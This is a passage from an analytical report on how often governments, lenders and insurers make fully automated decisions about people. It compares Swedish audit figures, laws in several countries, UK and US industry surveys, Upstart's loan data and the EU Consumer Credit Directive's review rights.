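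Even an official who sees a file may have little freedom to correct it. The agency tells officials handling parental benefit claims to leave alone any suspected error other than the one the system flagged, and to trust the system to flag the case again if necessary. This applies even to common errors for which no automatic check exists. The agency wants staff to respect the risk assessment it made when it set up the system, and the rule makes treatment more uniform. But it also prevents staff from catching errors the software missed, which is the part of human review that its defenders value most.

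The auditors also complained about responsibility and records. The Tax Agency had not delegated responsibility for automatic decisions to anyone, so it considered its director-general formally responsible for millions of them. At the Social Insurance Agency, an internal review of a related benefit found that the system had collected a lot of data before deciding but recorded very little of it, so reviewers could not fully judge whether the investigation had been sufficient.

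Only seven of the 13 agencies told people that they automated decisions. The others gave reasons for not doing so, including that no law required it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires agencies to inform people about automated decisions, at least those that fall under Article 22.

Ten agencies believed automation had led to more equal treatment, which is plausible, since every case goes through the same checks. None of the three audited agencies had analysed whether this was true. A later audit, Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), examined seven agencies, including the tax and social insurance authorities, and found that they rarely based their work to prevent ethnic discrimination on any analysis of the risks in their own decisions. This suggests that an agency might not notice if its software discriminated, but it is not evidence that the software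 does, since the audit also covers decisions by officials.

### Other countries

All the percentages so far are Swedish and can't be applied to other countries. In Germany, fully automated systems "have barely been used in administrative practice so far", according to *Germany*, a chapter on automation in public administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026). The chapter describes software that prepares decisions for officials as much more common. This is an expert judgement about the administration as a whole, not a count.

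German tax offices could be an exception, because tax law gives them wider powers to automate than most authorities have. The closest equivalent to Sweden's 89.7% would be the share of German income tax assessments issued with no official involved. In Finland, the association of municipalities (Kommunförbundet) told its members in a 2021 presentation, *Automatiskt beslutsfattande*, that automation in public administration "already exists", but gave no figure.

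The comparison therefore has no official shares of automated decisions for Germany, Finland, Norway and Australia. Benefit figures from any of these countries would need to separate applications from payments and recalculations, because in Sweden the automated share for housing allowance goes from zero to 90% depending on which are counted.

### The laws that authorise automation

Laws that allow fully automated government decisions are easier to compare than the numbers of such decisions. The SCHUFA judgment made clear that in the EU, these laws must provide for human intervention.

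#### Sweden

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, which came into force in 2018, states that an authority may take decisions automatically. Until then, six agencies had express permission to do so in special legislation or in the government's instructions to them, but others had automated decisions without it. The law confirmed an existing practice, some of it decades old.

The section is very short and doesn't restrict automation to simple cases or mention human intervention. The auditors, who had interviewed staff at the data protection authority and elsewhere, noted doubts about whether the section met the requirements for the exception in Article 22. They did not examine the question, because the legal basis for automation was outside the scope of their audit.

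Swedish law provides for human review elsewhere. Anyone dissatisfied with a benefit decision can ask the Social Insurance Agency to reconsider it, and officials handle all such requests. When the Tax Agency reconsiders an assessment, it must name the official who decided the reconsideration. The agency told the auditors that it could automate some of these reconsiderations if the law allowed. A court could well find that reconsideration by an official is a suitable measure even though section 28 doesn't mention it, but that would be harder if the law let the Tax Agency automate some of them.

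The auditors also found it unclear whether section 28 covered municipalities. Municipalities may now delegate decisions to software, with some exceptions. Sundsvall municipality's checklist for assessing automated decision-making, *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande*, states that the Local Government Act excludes procurement, decisions that nobody can appeal, and decisions that residents can challenge only on grounds of legality.

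#### Finland

Finland automated government decisions first and created a general legal basis for them afterwards. Parliament's constitutional law committee dealt with the issue in 2017 and 2019, in connection with the national incomes register and the immigration service. In 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority because its automated procedure had no adequate basis in law. Kommunförbundet reported in 2021 that a justice ministry working group was still drafting general legislation, including rules on which decisions authorities could automate and on officials' liability.

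Under rules that took effect in May 2023, a Finnish authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow rules the authority has written in advance, which excludes machine-learning models that derive their own. People must generally be able to demand a reconsideration, unless the authority has given them what they asked for.

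The Finnish law resolves many more of the questions about Article 22 than Sweden's section 28 does. It also deals sensibly with mixed cases like Ana's, because the software may do the rest if an official decides whether she is insured.

#### Germany

German law is stricter and more complicated. Tax, social security and general administration each have their own procedural code, and all three have contained provisions on full automation since 2017. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers general administration, permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it for that type of case and the authority has no discretion. A building authority that wanted to automate a permit would therefore need a separate provision allowing it, and if none existed, a legislature would have to pass one.

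Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code is more permissive. Tax offices may issue, correct and cancel assessments "exclusively by automated means" without further permission, as long as there is no reason for an official to process the individual case. Taxpayers can provide such a reason by writing in a special free-text field on the return, which sends the case to an official. The Swedish system handles comments in much the same way, but in Germany this is written into the law.

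Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think that the restrictive rules partly explain why German authorities have automated so little. Public distrust of how the state handles personal data has also slowed digital services in general. People strongly criticised the purely digital procedures for pandemic emergency aid and the property tax reform.

#### Norway, France and Australia

Norway has put its rules in the statutes of individual agencies. The act governing Nav, the welfare agency, allows fully automated decisions and gives people a right to have a person review them. The software may not apply conditions that call for discretion, unless the outcome is beyond doubt.

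France's 1978 data protection act now allows fully automated administrative decisions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked in their case. It may not use sensitive data or use software alone to decide an administrative appeal. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control.

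In Australia, which is outside the GDPR, social security legislation lets the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as one made by the head of the department.

### The limit to decisions without discretion

Finland, Germany and Norway all try to keep software from making decisions that require judgement. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, as in "the authority may waive repayment in cases of hardship". It has no discretion under a rule such as "anyone who earns less than €1,000 a month receives €100". German lawyers distinguish discretion from a margin of appreciation, which is the freedom to judge whether someone meets a vague condition, such as being suitable for a job. Section 35a rules out full automation when a decision involves either one.

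The limit exists for two main reasons. A computer can easily apply an income threshold but has no obvious way to recognise hardship that nobody has described to it. Courts can also fully check whether an authority applied a fixed rule correctly, but they normally leave it some room when it exercises discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that lawyers have interpreted section 35a as confined to cases that IT systems can manage easily and courts can review in full. They contrast tax law, which involves many routine decisions, with police law, where a decision can seriously restrict someone's freedom and the authority has to analyse each situation.

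Sweden has reached a similar result, although section 28 contains no such limit. Its agencies generally have officials decide cases that need an assessment, and several told the auditors that their rules were too complex to automate. A Swedish agency could change this practice on its own, while a German one would need a new law.

Even a rule that leaves no discretion may need interpretation before a computer can apply it. Suppose a benefit is available to anyone who earned less than €1,000 in March. Ana earned €900 for her work in March, but her employer also paid her €200 that month for overtime in February. A programmer has to decide whether to count money in the month people earn it or the month they receive it. If the statute doesn't settle the question, the programmer's choice is an interpretation of the law, and the software will apply it to everyone.

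Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income over shorter periods. Swedish agencies are aware that automated decisions can be wrong. Managers at the tax and social insurance authorities told the auditors that people who can turn legislation into code are critical to getting these decisions right, and the Social Insurance Agency's head of IT said such people are hard to find.

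Authorities also exercise judgement when they decide which cases the software should refer to an official. The Swedish Tax Agency sets the number of returns that officials examine according to the risk of error and the staff available. If it has fewer staff this year, a doubtful deduction that an official would have questioned last year may go through automatically, even though the tax rules haven't changed. The Norwegian exception for outcomes beyond doubt also requires judgement, because somebody has to define in advance which outcomes count as beyond doubt.

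The limit also does little about software that only advises officials, and German law puts few obstacles in its way, even where officials have discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out the risk that officials will nearly always follow the recommendation. If they did, the recommendation could count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA reasoning. A German authority would then be automating the kind of decision that section 35a doesn't allow it to automate.

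### How much of this automation is lawful

National law authorised practically all of the 121 million automatic decisions Sweden made in 2019, because section 28 was already in force. Some of them need no exception from Article 22 because they concern companies or have no significant effect on anyone, but the published totals don't show how many. Decisions on income tax and parental benefit, which clearly have legal effects, alone account for nearly eight million.

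EU law is unclear on decisions of that kind. If a court held that a statute must itself guarantee human intervention, section 28 would probably not meet that requirement, and millions of accurate tax assessments would lack a valid basis under the GDPR. If the court accepted safeguards elsewhere in Swedish law, most of these decisions would probably be lawful. The second outcome seems more likely to me for benefits, where officials already handle every request for reconsideration.

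The strongest evidence of automation without a proper legal basis predates the current laws. Finland's ombudsman's office was not satisfied in 2019 that the tax authority had a proper legal basis for automating decisions, and several Swedish agencies automated decisions before 2018 without express permission. Both legislatures responded by authorising the practice. German law, by contrast, permits more automation than most of the country's authorities have attempted.

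An automatic decision can be wrong even when the law allows the agency to automate it. For example, a parent who receives benefit for days spent at work has received it unlawfully. Sweden's parliament could remove most of the doubt about section 28 by adding a sentence that guarantees review by an official, but the agencies would still have to check samples of their automatic decisions to find the wrong ones. Two of the three audited agencies had stopped doing this.

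## How many credit decisions are made without a loan officer

There seems to be no count of automated credit decisions as complete as Sweden's count of government decisions. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, financial firms described 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for banks, reports that 91% of its loans need no human involvement on its side. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of loans. Upstart's figure is more relevant to an applicant like Ana, but it leaves out everyone who didn't get a loan.

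### How a lender processes an application

Online lenders mostly follow the same steps, though not always in the same order. They usually begin by checking that the applicant is a real person and is who they claim to be. Software compares the applicant's name, address and date of birth with other records, and the lender may ask for a photograph of their passport. The software also checks for signs of fraud, such as a telephone number that has appeared on five other applications that week. If something doesn't match, the software may refer the application to an employee or end it.

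The bank then requests Ana's record from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts and repayments. The bank adds what she entered on the form and perhaps, with her permission, the transactions in her current account. A learned model calculates her score from all this.

The software also applies policy rules, which are conditions written by the bank's staff. A bank might refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past three years, or anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. Ana could have an excellent score and still fail one of these rules. An automatic refusal therefore does not always involve a learned model.

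Finally, the software combines the results. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores at least 620 and passes the rules, refuses everyone below 560, and refers only those in between to a loan officer. The officer can ask for a payslip or telephone the applicant, and may then approve the loan. People at the bank chose the cut-offs, but nobody considers the individual cases in the other two groups.

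Employees can also handle a file without considering whether to lend. One may compare Ana's face with her passport photograph, or check that a payslip is genuine after the software has approved the loan. The bank could truthfully say that a person worked on her application, but this work would hardly count as meaningful involvement in the credit decision, because that person didn't assess whether she could repay.

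### What the British regulators asked

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times. The third survey, published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The rest included consumer lenders and credit brokers, but also fund managers and stock exchanges, which don't lend to individuals.

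The firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, which on a literal reading is about 13% of all uses. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The text refers to uses of AI, but the chart labels the same results as percentages of firms, so small differences between the categories mean little.

The more important definition is that of "semi-autonomous" systems, which can make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to involve a human in critical or ambiguous ones. Ana's bank fits this definition because it sends its middle group of applications to a loan officer. If the software decides 950 of every 1,000 applications and refers the other 50, it makes 95% of the decisions without a person, but none of them would appear in the 2% because the system is semi-autonomous.

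Counting uses of AI also doesn't show how many decisions each one involves. Large UK banks had a median of 39 uses, so at the median bank, using AI to decide every consumer loan could count as just one use, or 2.6% of the total. Retail banking accounted for 11% of the uses in the survey, half the share of operations and IT.

Even a perfect count of AI decisions would leave out some automatic refusals. The regulators defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including systems that perform tasks that once required it. A scoring model fits this definition, but a rule that refuses anyone under 18 probably doesn't.

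### The survey of October 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports on the fourth survey. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, now usually with a language model.

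Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents. The firms could report more than one kind:

| What the agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act on their own, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% comes to about two firms. It is a share of firms with a particular type of agent, while the similar-looking 2024 figure was a share of AI uses, so the two surveys don't show that full automation stayed at the same level.

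An ordinary credit-scoring model isn't an agent in the usual sense, because it calculates a number and other software acts on it. A bank could therefore refuse 500 people a day by score and truthfully report that it has no agents with broad autonomy. A lender that does use an agent might also fall outside the 2%. If the agent sends a refusal whenever the score is below 560, it acts within predefined rules and belongs with the 46%, even though no person considers the applicant.

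DIGIT also reports that no more than 9% of firms (nine or ten firms) used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, while 16% already used them for automated messages to customers. Financial firms are evidently cautious about letting this new technology make important decisions. But lenders could automate loan decisions long before they had agents, and these figures don't show how many do.

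The growth of generative AI, which produces text and images, makes shares of AI systems even harder to interpret. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, while foundation models, the large models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses in 2024. The categories are not identical, but the change is large. If a bank gives its lawyers and programmers 50 new writing and coding tools, the share of its systems that decide loans falls, even if it processes every loan as before.

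The regulators describe the results as evidence about the participating firms. They also warn that changes in the sample and questions limit comparisons between years. This affects the reported rise in the share of firms using AI, from 75% in 2024 to 86%.

### Upstart's count of loans

Unlike the British surveys, Upstart publishes the share of loans that are fully automated. It connects borrowers to more than 100 American banks and credit unions, and its software assesses the applicants. Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 new loans in the third quarter of 2025, of which 91%, or about 390,000, were fully automated.

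Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated only if there was "no human involvement required by the Company" from the first request for an interest rate until the borrower received the money. For car loans, this period ends when the borrower signs the agreement. If an Upstart employee has to check a payslip, the loan is excluded from the 91%, even if software alone decided that the applicant was creditworthy. The share of loans in which software made the credit decision could therefore be higher than 91%.

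The definition is also loose because it covers only Upstart's own staff. As Pape (2026) explains in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, Upstart's partner banks are the lenders of record. An employee at one of those banks could in principle look at a loan that Upstart counts as fully automated and includes in the 91%, though that probably happens rarely for small personal loans, since speed is much of what the banks are paying for.

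This uncertainty may soon matter less, because Upstart has applied to set up a national bank. According to Pape, that bank would replace the partner banks as the main originator of Upstart's loans. Upstart's figure would then describe what happened at the lender itself, at least for the loans its own bank made.

The more serious gap is that the 91% covers only loans that people received, so it leaves out refusals. Upstart also reports a conversion rate (loans divided by rate inquiries) of 20.6%. This implies about 2.08 million inquiries, of which roughly 1.65 million did not lead to a loan. Some of those inquiries ended in a refusal, while in others the person saw the interest rate and went elsewhere or gave up halfway through.

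In theory, the share of inquiries handled without Upstart's staff could be from 19%, if employees looked at every inquiry that didn't become a loan, to 98%, if they looked at none. It must be near the top of that range, because employees would have had to read almost 18,000 inquiries a day, including weekends, to get through all the unsuccessful ones. Software almost certainly turned away most of the people who were refused, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

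Even the 2.08 million figure leaves some people out, because Upstart counts only inquiries it estimates to be legitimate. An honest applicant whom the software mistook for a fraudster may be missing from both the loan and inquiry counts.

The automation rate was also 91% a year earlier, when Upstart arranged 188,149 loans. The number of loans that involved its staff therefore rose from about 17,000 to about 39,000, while the average loan shrank from about $8,400 to $6,700. A constant automation rate can hide changes like these, and a lender that adds many small, simple loans may find it easier to keep its rate high.

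A high automation rate doesn't show that the decisions were good. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, forecasts that personal loans from several quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding its smallest loans, will earn less than their target returns. Loan officers might have done no better in the same economy. The forecast also covers only people who received a loan, so it doesn't show whether the refusals were right.

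Regular statistics from central banks and supervisors cover topics such as lending volume, interest rates and arrears, but they generally don't record whether a loan officer considered the application. A supervisor could ask lenders for this information, as Sweden's auditors did with government agencies.

### Cards and instalments at the checkout

The clearest cases of full automation are probably the smallest loans. When a customer asks to pay for a €60 pair of shoes in instalments, a "buy now, pay later" company decides while she waits at the checkout. If such a company received 100,000 requests a day and an employee spent only one minute on each, it would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and customers would have to queue. Even without a published rate, we can reasonably assume that software decides nearly all of these requests.

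Credit card decisions are less uniform. A bank may refer a doubtful application for a new card to staff, as it would with a loan. But once the customer has the card, software usually decides whether to accept each payment, and it may also raise or lower the credit limit. A lower limit can matter a good deal to someone who relies on the card for groceries, but a count of applications would miss that decision because the customer didn't apply for the change.

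Small loans can make up most credit decisions while accounting for little of the money lent. If Ana buys 20 things in instalments of this kind, at €60 each, and takes out one €200,000 mortgage that an officer approves, software has made 95% of her credit decisions but has decided less than 1% of the money she borrowed. A single automation rate for all consumer credit would therefore be a poor guide to how mortgages are decided.

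### Mortgages and business loans

Lenders have more reasons to assign a person to a mortgage application than to a small loan. Someone has to establish what the house is worth and whether the seller owns it, and the applicant often needs more documents to prove income. The loan is also large enough to justify the cost of an underwriter, the employee who judges its risk.

American mortgage lenders commonly use automated underwriting systems, which recommend approval or refer the application for closer examination. Federal rules require many of these lenders to report which system they used and what result it gave. These reports are the closest thing to official data on automation in lending, but they don't show how much thought an underwriter gave each case.

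Business loans range from a €5,000 overdraft for a hairdresser to a loan for a factory. A lender can score the hairdresser much as it scores Ana, but its staff will want to read the factory's accounts and talk to the managers. Article 22 protects a hairdresser who trades under her own name, but not a limited company, even one with the same shop and the same debts.

### When a lender needs to automate

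In the EU, a lender that refuses applications automatically will usually rely on the contract exception. Its argument that automation is necessary is more convincing for some products than for others.

The argument that automation is necessary is strong for buying shoes on credit, because checkout credit is of little use if the answer comes the next morning, and no company could employ enough people to answer at once. It is weaker for a €5,000 loan, which bank officers used to approve and still could, more slowly and at greater cost. For a mortgage that takes six weeks anyway, a lender would struggle to explain why nobody could spend half an hour reading the application before refusing it. If the Council's looser reading of "necessary" becomes law, lenders will no longer have to show that an officer couldn't have decided.

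It is also unclear whether refusing a customer instalments at the checkout is significant enough for the ban on fully automated decisions to apply, which is the issue in the Universal Versand case now before the CJEU. If the refusal isn't significant enough, the lender won't need an exception to the ban.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, avoids several of these disputes. Member states had to write it into national law by November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not loans secured on a home. Unlike the old directive, it includes small and interest-free loans, and therefore much "buy now, pay later" credit.

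The directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. If a lender refuses an application and the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must tell the consumer this and explain how to contest the result.

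The directive's right to a review applies if the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on it. Ana can therefore ask for a review even if an officer made the final decision, provided that software helped assess her. The bank can't avoid this right by having someone confirm two hundred refusals in a morning. The right also doesn't depend on how significant the effect is, so the customer who was refused €60 in instalments has it too, if the directive covers that type of credit.

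The directive provides for a review after a refusal, but it doesn't require anyone to look at Ana's application beforehand. It also doesn't expressly lift the ban in Article 22, so a bank that automates the whole decision presumably still needs the contract exception or her explicit consent.

A review doesn't require the bank to change its decision. The directive allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. An officer can correct Ana's salary figure and assess her again, but he can't overlook a low income because he feels sorry for her.

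Consumers get these rights through national law. If a country is late in passing that law, its residents generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. The rules are also too new to provide useful evidence on how many people have asked for a review.

A separate EU directive from 2014 requires mortgage lenders to tell a refused applicant, where applicable, that the decision was based on automated processing. It contains no comparable right to a human review, so the applicant must rely on Article 22. This is rather odd, because she has more at stake than the person buying shoes. If an underwriter really considered her case, she may have no right under either law to have a second person look at it.

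### The American duty to give reasons

American law focuses on explaining the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses without giving specific reasons, the applicant has 60 days to request them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Official guidance on the regulation covers systems that automatically refuse applicants because of a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, and requires the lender to disclose that factor. Automatic refusal is thus an accepted practice in American lending, provided the lender explains it.

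A lender that uses a learned model has to extract those reasons from it. In the 2024 British survey, 81% of firms that used AI had some method for this. The most common, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks factors by their overall effect on the model's output. It can show that income matters more than age across all applicants, but not why the model refused Ana.

Shapley values, which 64% of firms used, can do that because they assign each factor in Ana's application a share of the difference between her result and the average. Suppose the average applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, and the model estimates Ana's chance at 84% from her income alone, 89% from her repayment history alone, and 80% from both.

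Income lowers the estimate by 6 points if it comes first and by 9 if it comes after her history, an average of 7.5. Her history lowers it by 1 or 4 points, an average of 2.5. The two averages add up to the full 10 points, so the bank can give income as the main reason.

The calculation is correct but uses the wrong salary, so the reason helps Ana most if the letter also states the salary the bank used. Even if she then calls, the Act doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider.

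The applicant has somewhat stronger rights if the mistake is in her credit record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the lender must name the bureau whose report it used, and the bureau must investigate if she disputes an entry. The lender must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision. In Europe, since the SCHUFA ruling, that statement could be legally wrong if the lender drew strongly on a score the bureau had calculated.

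Unlike the GDPR, the duty to give reasons extends to companies that apply for credit, although larger businesses generally have to ask for them.

### Which practices the law allows

The table compares some common arrangements for a consumer loan that isn't secured on a home. It assumes that the applicant is refused and that no health or other sensitive data is used.

| What the lender does | EU | UK | United States |
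|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, and the lender explains the decision and offers a review by an officer | Allowed if an exception to the ban applies | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software refuses, and the lender explains the decision but offers no review | Breach | Breach | Allowed |
| Software refuses, and the lender won't say more than that the score was too low | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Officers confirm almost every refusal without considering the file | Treated as automated, so an exception and a review are needed | Treated as automated, so the safeguards apply | Allowed if the lender gives specific reasons |

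Most of Upstart's loans would need an exception in the EU, but the company lends to Americans and has no such ban to comply with. Its figures are the best count of individual decisions, but they can't be used to identify breaches of Article 22. The British surveys cover a country that had such a rule until February 2026, but they don't count decisions.

The 2024 survey gives some support to the view that European-style data protection law holds lenders back. In it, 23% of firms called data protection and privacy a large regulatory constraint on their use of AI and another 29% called it a medium one, more than for any other set of rules. But the question covered data protection in general, so the firms may have been thinking of security or consent as much as automated decisions.

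Firms seem to have more trouble with explanations. In the same survey, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partially understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied it. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material by 2026, up from 35%, and 34% of firms named limited insight into external systems as an obstacle to adopting them. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just credit scoring, but a bank that doesn't know how a supplier's score works will struggle to give Ana a proper reason in Dublin, Manchester or Ohio.

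A regulator could settle much of the uncertainty with a short questionnaire. For each type of credit, it would ask lenders how many applications their software approved and refused on its own, how many applications officers approved and refused after a referral, and how many refusals the lender reversed on request. Lenders already must record their decisions to run their business, so most could probably answer from their own systems.

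## How many insurance decisions are made without an employee

Nobody seems to publish a count of automated insurance decisions like Sweden's count of government decisions. Existing surveys count insurers, models or uses of AI, but they suggest that insurers automate approvals more readily than refusals. In a 2025 survey of American health insurers that sell to individuals, 68% were using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests for treatment, compared with 12% for refusing them. Even so, the two best-known disputes over automated insurance decisions concern refusals, and in both the insurer maintains that its software did not make the decision.

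A single automation rate for insurance would mean very little, because an insurer makes three kinds of decision about a customer: it sets a price and accepts or rejects the application, it pays claims, and it refuses claims.

### Setting the price and accepting the customer

Suppose Ana wants to insure her car and enters her age, address, car model and past accidents on an insurer's website. The software takes a base premium of €400 and multiplies it by 1.3 because she is a new driver, 0.9 because she lives in a quiet district and 1.1 for the type of car. She sees a price of about €515. Actuaries worked out these factors from past claims, but no employee looked at her details.

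The same thing happens if a broker types in her details. European insurers took only 19% of their non-life premiums and 9% of their life premiums through digital channels, according to the *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. Software must set a much larger share of prices, since a customer who buys in person usually gets a computed price too.

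Before calculating a price, the software checks whether the insurer is willing to cover the customer. If the insurer excludes anyone with a recent drink-driving conviction, the website won't offer such a driver a quote. This refusal is fully automated and probably appears in no statistics, because it leads to neither a policy nor a claim.

Life insurers ask about health, so they refer more applications to staff. The software may immediately accept a 30-year-old who reports no illnesses, and send an applicant with a heart condition to an underwriter. The underwriter can ask for a doctor's report and then charge more, exclude the condition or turn the applicant down.

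Insurers have been careful about adding learned models to pricing and underwriting. EIOPA found that several use AI there only as a "challenger model", comparing its results with those of their existing method. A model used this way doesn't decide any applications, even if it processes all of them.

### Paying a claim

Suppose somebody steals Ana's bicycle and she reports the theft in her insurer's app. The software checks that her policy was in force, that it covers theft and that the amount is below the limit for automatic payment. It also looks for signs of fraud, such as a second claim for the same bicycle. If the claim passes every check, the software subtracts the deductible (the part of the loss Ana must bear) and pays the rest. If the claim fails any check, the software refers it to an employee.

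Insurers decide small claims without an employee mainly because checking them costs more than it saves. If an employee's time costs €40 per claim, checking 1,000 claims costs €40,000. If the claims are for €300 each and the checks stop 20 wrong payments, they save €6,000. If the claims are for €30,000 each, the same checks save €600,000, so insurers set an amount above which an employee checks the claim.

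Few insurance companies publish the share of decisions they make without an employee. Lemonade, an American online insurer, told investors in its 2020 stock market filing that its claims bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. A year later, after criticism of how it used claimants' videos, the company said it never used AI to decline claims automatically. Both statements could be true if fixed rules rather than AI produced the automatic refusals, for instance when a loss was smaller than the deductible.

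Parametric insurance goes further by removing the assessment of the loss. A policy might pay a farmer €5,000 if a weather station records less than 50 millimetres of rain in a month. If the station records 51, the software pays nothing, however badly the crops did. About 10% of the insurers in EIOPA's survey offered such products.

Many automatic payments are also partial refusals. If a customer claims €600 for a bicycle and the software pays €350 because it was four years old, the insurer will probably record the claim as settled without staff, but the customer may feel that a computer refused €250 of it.

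### Why insurers refer refusals

A refusal often depends on facts that no database contains. If Ana's policy excludes theft from an unlocked shed, somebody has to find out whether the shed was locked. The insurer also needs a reason it can defend if she complains to an ombudsman or sues, and an employee's note is more useful for that than a fraud score.

However, an insurer also saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody disputes, so its commercial reasons for care are strongest when customers are likely to complain. Small claims are a particular problem. If a proper review costs €60 and the claim is for €50, the insurer spends more by reviewing and rightly refusing the claim than by paying it. It can pay without a review, or it can find a very cheap way to refuse.

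Referral to an employee is common but not universal. EIOPA lists the "denial and approval of claims", chatbots and online advertising among the uses of AI with relatively high levels of automation, but it does not report a separate level for denials.

### What European insurers report

EIOPA's survey describes 209 insurers in 22 EU countries as of 2022. Half of those that answered used AI in non-life insurance and 24% used it in life insurance. These are shares of insurers, so a company with one chatbot counts as much as one that settles a million claims by software. The figures are also rather uncertain, since 61% of the 209 reported using AI in answer to a different question.

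Insurers used AI in fraud detection (82 insurers), claims management (78), pricing (71) and underwriting (62), though some may have included uses they were only planning. In most uses, the system suggested an answer and a person made the final decision, which EIOPA calls augmentation. The most common algorithms were fairly simple and explainable.

EIOPA (2026), a newer survey, covers only generative AI. About 65% of the 347 insurers that responded, from 25 countries, already used it. Internal work, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the uses. Most insurers were still experimenting.

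*Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that keeping a "human in the loop" remains a stated core principle, and that insurers have little appetite for letting AI agents act freely with customers. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses involved agents, mostly at an early stage, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

None of this shows that a person decides most claims. The software that pays for Ana's bicycle may apply fixed rules from the 1990s, so a survey of generative AI would not count it. A tool that summarises a medical report for an employee counts as internal and supervised, even if the employee reads only the summary before refusing the claim.

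Insurers don't want a person involved in every case. Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) argues that oversight of the whole system is sufficient, and that human intervention in low-risk applications should be limited to "material decisions or anomalies". An insurer could meet that standard by checking a monthly sample of automatic payments. Such checks are a sensible way to find software faults, and the Swedish agencies could have done more of them, but they aren't human intervention in an individual case.

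### What American insurers report

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, asks more directly to what extent models make decisions. DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues analyse the answers in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. They cover 93 health insurers, which 16 states required to respond by January 2025. Of these insurers, 84% used AI.

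Many questions concern prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. In the individual market, 76 companies answered:

| Use of AI in prior authorisation | Using, planning or exploring | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| To approve requests | 52 companies (68%) | 29 companies (38%) |
| To deny requests | 9 companies (12%) | 4 companies (5%) |

The right-hand column is approximate. When asked a more general question, only 18 companies reported having any AI in production for prior authorisation.

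One company said it intended its model to approve a request automatically or pass it to a human, "and NOT to deny authorizations". The cautious bank's system has the same design. Other companies use AI only to read forms or find the relevant passage in a patient's records.

The survey also asked companies what percentage of their models run with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and 21 answered 5%. Only two reported as much as 75%. Companies were instructed to leave out generalised linear models, a traditional statistical method that insurers often use in pricing.

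These percentages count models, not decisions, so they have the same weakness as the British surveys of financial firms. One respondent complained that the question was very poorly worded and asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

The NAIC also surveyed 161 life insurers and found that they used AI mainly for marketing and underwriting, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*. Some used models to support staff and others to automate tasks fully.

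The health survey's definition of AI leaves another important gap. The NAIC defined AI as systems that recognise patterns without somebody programming the result in advance, and excluded fixed scorecards and tables. The 12% would therefore not include software that refuses claims by comparing two codes.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A doctor who bills for a test gives codes for the test and the patient's diagnosis, and PxDx checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts the combination. If it does, the claim moves quickly towards payment. If not, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to sign off the denial.

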